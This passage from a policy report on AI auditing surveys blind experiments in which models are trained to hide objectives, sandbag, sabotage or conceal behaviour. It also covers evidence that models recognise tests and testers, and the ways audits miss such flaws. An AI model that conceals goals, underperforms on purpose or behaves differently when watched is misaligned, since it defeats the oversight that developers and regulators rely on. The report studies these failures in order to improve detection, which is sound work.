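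They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Many of their co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some interest in the demand for audits. But they are unusually frank about what a limited audit can't find. PIP would probably have passed at level 1, because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them.

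Higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's conclusion is right for one system but doesn't hold for the company as a whole. The public version of a model may be well protected while staff use another version with fewer safeguards. A developer may also change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Two safe components can be dangerous in combination, as the Nimrod's modifications were. A secure public interface also doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights from the company's servers.

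SB 315 does not specify a level of assurance. An auditor could satisfy parts of it with interviews and documents, which would be close to level 1, but a detailed assessment of internal controls seems to require roughly level 2. Illinois could make the reports much easier to compare by requiring each auditor to state the level used.

Even a level 4 audit would not cover a harm outside its scope. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws leave out harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Illinois uses a similar definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could pass its audit while its chatbot harmed thousands of vulnerable users one at a time, because no single incident would injure more than 50 people.

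### Public or private auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes, most of them American, to see when governments do more of the audit work themselves. The regimes included those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices, medical software and company accounts.

The researchers scored each industry on how uncertain and severe its risks were, how costly it was to verify safety and how sensitive the information was. Where they had no direct measure, they used rough substitutes, such as judging uncertainty partly by how many technical standards were still under development. Public bodies tended to be more involved where these scores were high and where a few companies dominated the market. Public bodies did much of the checking in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private bodies tested radio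 devices and the government mainly supervised the testers.

Stein and colleagues recommend that governments help carry out AI tests that need deep access to a model or could reveal how to misuse it. Private firms could do the more routine audits of governance and security under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this, as nuclear regulators do. Because there are few frontier developers, a public body could plausibly examine all of them, whereas the FDA could never examine all food imports.

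The study describes how governments divide auditing work but does not measure which division is safest. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works better when its auditors suit the industry's risks, and they acknowledge that politics and history also shaped the nine regimes. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet the FAA delegated much of its checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

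Paying an auditor from public funds removes the company's influence over its fee, but political pressure can still give the auditor a reason to be lenient. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants good relations with AI companies might not welcome a damaging report about one of them.

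In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue for another kind of auditor, one with no contract with the company. Journalists, academics and campaign groups can choose to investigate what the company would rather they left alone, but the company can deny them access. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, saying that their methods broke its privacy rules.

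Raji and colleagues want legal protection and access for outside auditors, a national system for reporting AI incidents, and a body to accredit and oversee auditors. They also stress that someone has to act on the findings. The Digital Services Act provides some of this access by giving approved researchers a right to certain platform data, and X was fined partly for obstructing it. Outside auditors are unlikely to get as much access as METR's staff at Anthropic, but they can publish without anyone's permission. Each kind of auditor could catch problems the other misses.

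### Whether anyone has measured less harm

The number of audit laws, reports and registered auditors measures only adoption. None of the New York, Facebook or European records includes a comparison that would show whether audits reduced discrimination, loss of privacy or exposure to harmful content. The frontier AI audits in Illinois have not begun.

The best evidence that auditing AI changes anything comes from a voluntary audit by outsiders. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. It named the software's makers, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' software in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7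 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

This suggests that public exposure led companies to fix a measurable fault within about a year, without any law. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not show that those two had improved less than the named companies. The named companies might also have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test. The study measured errors, not how people were affected when somebody relied on the software.

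Researchers could get better evidence on New York's law by sending matched applications from fictional men and women to employers before and after each employer's first audit, then comparing the change with that at similar employers elsewhere. Employers that publish audits may be the ones whose tools already performed well, which could bias the comparison.

Frontier developers are harder to study. Researchers can't compare developers in Illinois with those in states without audits, because the same few companies offer the same models in all of them. Companies just below the $500 million revenue threshold could serve as a comparison group, but there may be only a handful. The harms the law targets are also too rare for such a comparison.

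Illinois could learn something sooner by counting near misses and less serious faults. Its emergency management agency must publish anonymised information about critical incidents every year from January 2029. A rise in reported incidents could reflect more honest reporting, as it did at British Airways. The law also mostly limits critical incidents to those involving death, injury or major damage, so the state may receive few reports. The state would learn more if it also recorded the faults auditors find and how quickly developers fix them, and paid a second team to repeat some audits.

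## Experiments on what AI audits detect

Nobody has measured whether AI audits reduce harm, but researchers can measure whether auditors find a planted flaw. In a blind audit experiment, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is. The organisers can then compare the auditors' report with the actual flaw, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat compared auditors' readings with their own. If the organisers include some models without a planted flaw, they can also count false alarms.

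### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It concerns a weakness in how developers train language models. A second model, called a reward model, scores the language model's answers, and the language model learns to give answers that score well, whether or not they serve the user.

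*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Marks and colleagues made to exploit this weakness. They trained it on invented documents about a research paper that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

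To win, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting what it knew about reward models; the chocolate was only a symptom of this. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to a later study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The winning teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the losing team could only query the model.

The result suggests that deeper access helps, but the evidence is weak because only one team lost, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The winners had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which of the two mattered.

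### AI agents as auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the same audit and compare tools. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent audit the Marks model. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these figures may overstate its ability.

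They also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. It uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in other models, but a person had to read its many suspicious transcripts.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

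| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a second AI model that writes many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. When the honesty tool was used, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

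Even the best figure overstates what a regulator could expect, because someone would still have to work out which of a report's ten competing diagnoses was right. Every model in AuditBench also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms.

### False alarms

False alarms were the main problem in a blind game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which tested whether auditors could spot models that "sandbag", or conceal how capable they are. Two of the five models sandbagged on some tests. The other three did not, but they had harmless oddities, such as switching languages.

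After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two right.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

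Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged scores over thousands of conversations. Combining scores in a similar way had helped the melon farm score 96% before a deadly outbreak. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, so the experiment shows that Anthropic's method passes an easy test.

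Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, counted false alarms in more detail. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 models, for instance by making a known risk factor appear protective. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 16 minutes.

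GPT-6 Astra also reported hundreds of problems other than the planted flaws. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. In nearly every successful run, the planted flaw came first in the list, which would help a reader. But GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the researchers couldn't find the first problem listed.

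False alarms matter most when serious flaws are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and an audit catches 80% of flawed models but flags 20% of sound ones. The audit will flag 4 flawed models and 19 sound ones, so more than four in five alarms will be false. A developer could reasonably ask for more evidence before delaying a release, and a regulator would need a second, more precise check.

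### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems that auditors with more access could find. They wanted auditors to be able to examine and modify the model's internals and to see information such as its training data and documentation. Later experiments support part of this claim.

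Queries were enough for the stroke models. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions became hardly any more accurate when Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two of the models. This may not hold for language models, which accept any text, because a stroke model takes only 25 inputs and returns one number. The instructions also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple purpose-written script found all 24 flaws.

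The best tools in AuditBench also worked without access to the models' internals, but some needed control over the exact text that enters the model, which public chat services usually don't allow. "Black-box access" can therefore mean different kinds of access, and a law that grants it should specify which kind.

**Weights.** In AuditBench, tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models most strongly trained not to confess. Newer tools may do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built one that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), agents with this tool won the Marks game 12–15% of the time, four to five times as often as agents without it. However,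 its output often includes false details, so auditors have to confirm what it suggests by other means.

**Permission to train the model.** In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator may not need that proof to judge how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training is the relevant measure.

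**Training data.** Bricken and colleagues found that searching the training data was one of the keys to winning the Marks game. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that earlier tools for reading a model's internals also worked by leading the auditor back to the incriminating data. But more data can make an audit worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better with only the pretraining data than with all the training data. Agents with the full set assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage.

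No blind experiment appears to have tested what access to staff and internal records adds to an AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. The agents that searched the wrong data lend this some support, since an engineer could have told them where to look. Researchers could test the idea by letting half the teams in a blind game interview the people who trained the model.

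Casper and colleagues were probably right that auditors need deeper access to find flaws that a language model has learned to conceal. But auditors with deeper access have also failed often, and their skill with a tool seems to matter about as much as having it. Auditors in Illinois could cite the Marks game to argue that weights and training data are "reasonably necessary".

### Models that recognise a test

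In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate but revealed little about emissions in ordinary driving. Researchers helped expose the deception by measuring emissions on the road.

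AI tests can mislead in a similar way, although a model may learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone programming it to. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 2% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of an auditor's tests and gives no harmful answers in those. In 1,000 test conversations, the auditor will see about two harmful answers instead of 20, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

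Developers have acknowledged the problem in their system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of the card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised the tests so often that the company didn't trust the results (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

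A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never mentioned a test in seven of those ten. The tool also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on how many points in each transcript the researchers sampled, and because nobody can directly observe what a model has recognised. But the signs became less frequent, or at least no more frequent, when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

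A model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour, but good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence whether or not it does. Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed, which would be equivalent to measuring cars' emissions on the road. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit Transluce, objects that sampling real use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Volkswagen's case supports both of them, because road measurements caught the deception, but only after the company had sold millions of cars.

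### Models that recognise the tester

Models can also behave differently depending on who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. These included well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

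The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Invented employees of the same organisations had a weaker effect in the same direction. Claude did not refuse more requests.

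Some individuals had a much larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious. The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

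Effects of a point or two would rarely overturn an audit. But the effects were largest for safety researchers, and well-known safety researchers are the sort of people who audit AI models. Tests that use invented names could also miss behaviour that depends on a real name. Auditors could guard against both problems by repeating some tests under several identities.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed much of this. The latest Claude and GPT models mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 3% of cases, while some older models had done so in 30% or more. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent Google model, still did so in 63%. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentions tests more often, but it used different tasks. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor guide to how often it recognises one.

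### Planted flaws and natural ones

Blind experiments need planted flaws so that researchers know what the auditors should find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these flaws may be unusually easy to detect, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small part of the model, while a natural flaw could be spread more widely through it.

Planting can also make a flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had released for auditing experiments and found that the training had damaged many of them. Some repeated themselves in ordinary chat or could no longer explain their answers. Across 19 models, a common tool for reading internals tended to work better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Other models had obvious traces of the planted behaviour in their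 internal activity, which would help an auditor. Detection rates for planted flaws could therefore be too high or too low for natural ones, probably depending on the training method.

Taylor and colleagues add that a flaw may be better hidden when it is trained in deliberately than when it arises by accident. Their game is most informative about a developer who sets out to deceive auditors, as PIP did with its implants.

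### From finding to fixing

These experiments end when the auditor names the flaw, but someone still has to repair it, and knowing the cause can help a great deal. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. An outsider who could only query the model could have reported the odd replies, but would have had trouble tracing them to the data.

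Developers sometimes fix a safety problem in a product rather than in the model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with some child safety problems in its newest models by changing the standing instructions in its own chat product. It was still working on a training fix for later models. Other companies' products that use the same models don't automatically have those instructions, so an auditor who checked only Anthropic's chat product might close the finding too early.

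### Whether detection is keeping up

Optimists can point out that auditors also benefit from progress in AI. The agent in AuditBench ran on a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. Agents can repeat an audit cheaply, while teams of human experts are scarce. Anthropic has also used its tool for reading model internals in real audits before release, so the new methods have been applied beyond tests with planted flaws.

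The audited models may also improve, which would make them harder to audit. In AuditBench, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the models that were hardest to audit. The models audited in these experiments were fairly old or weak, and today's leading models may be better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 could sometimes tell when testers had written words on its behalf, which makes this common testing method less reliable. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

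Auditors might not notice that they are missing a larger share of faults. Suppose audits find half of a model's 10 serious faults, and later find a fifth of its successor's 25. Both reports list five faults, but the audits missed five in the first model and 20 in the second. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model. If audits get weaker as AI models grow, the audited score can stay flat while the true score falls. The gap between the two scores can close if detection improves.

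The published detection rates don't show which is happening, because each experiment used different models, flaws, tools and criteria for success. Researchers could find out by planting the same flaws in several generations of models and giving each generation to the best auditors of its time. They would also need to include models without planted flaws in each generation, since auditors can raise their detection rate by flagging more models.
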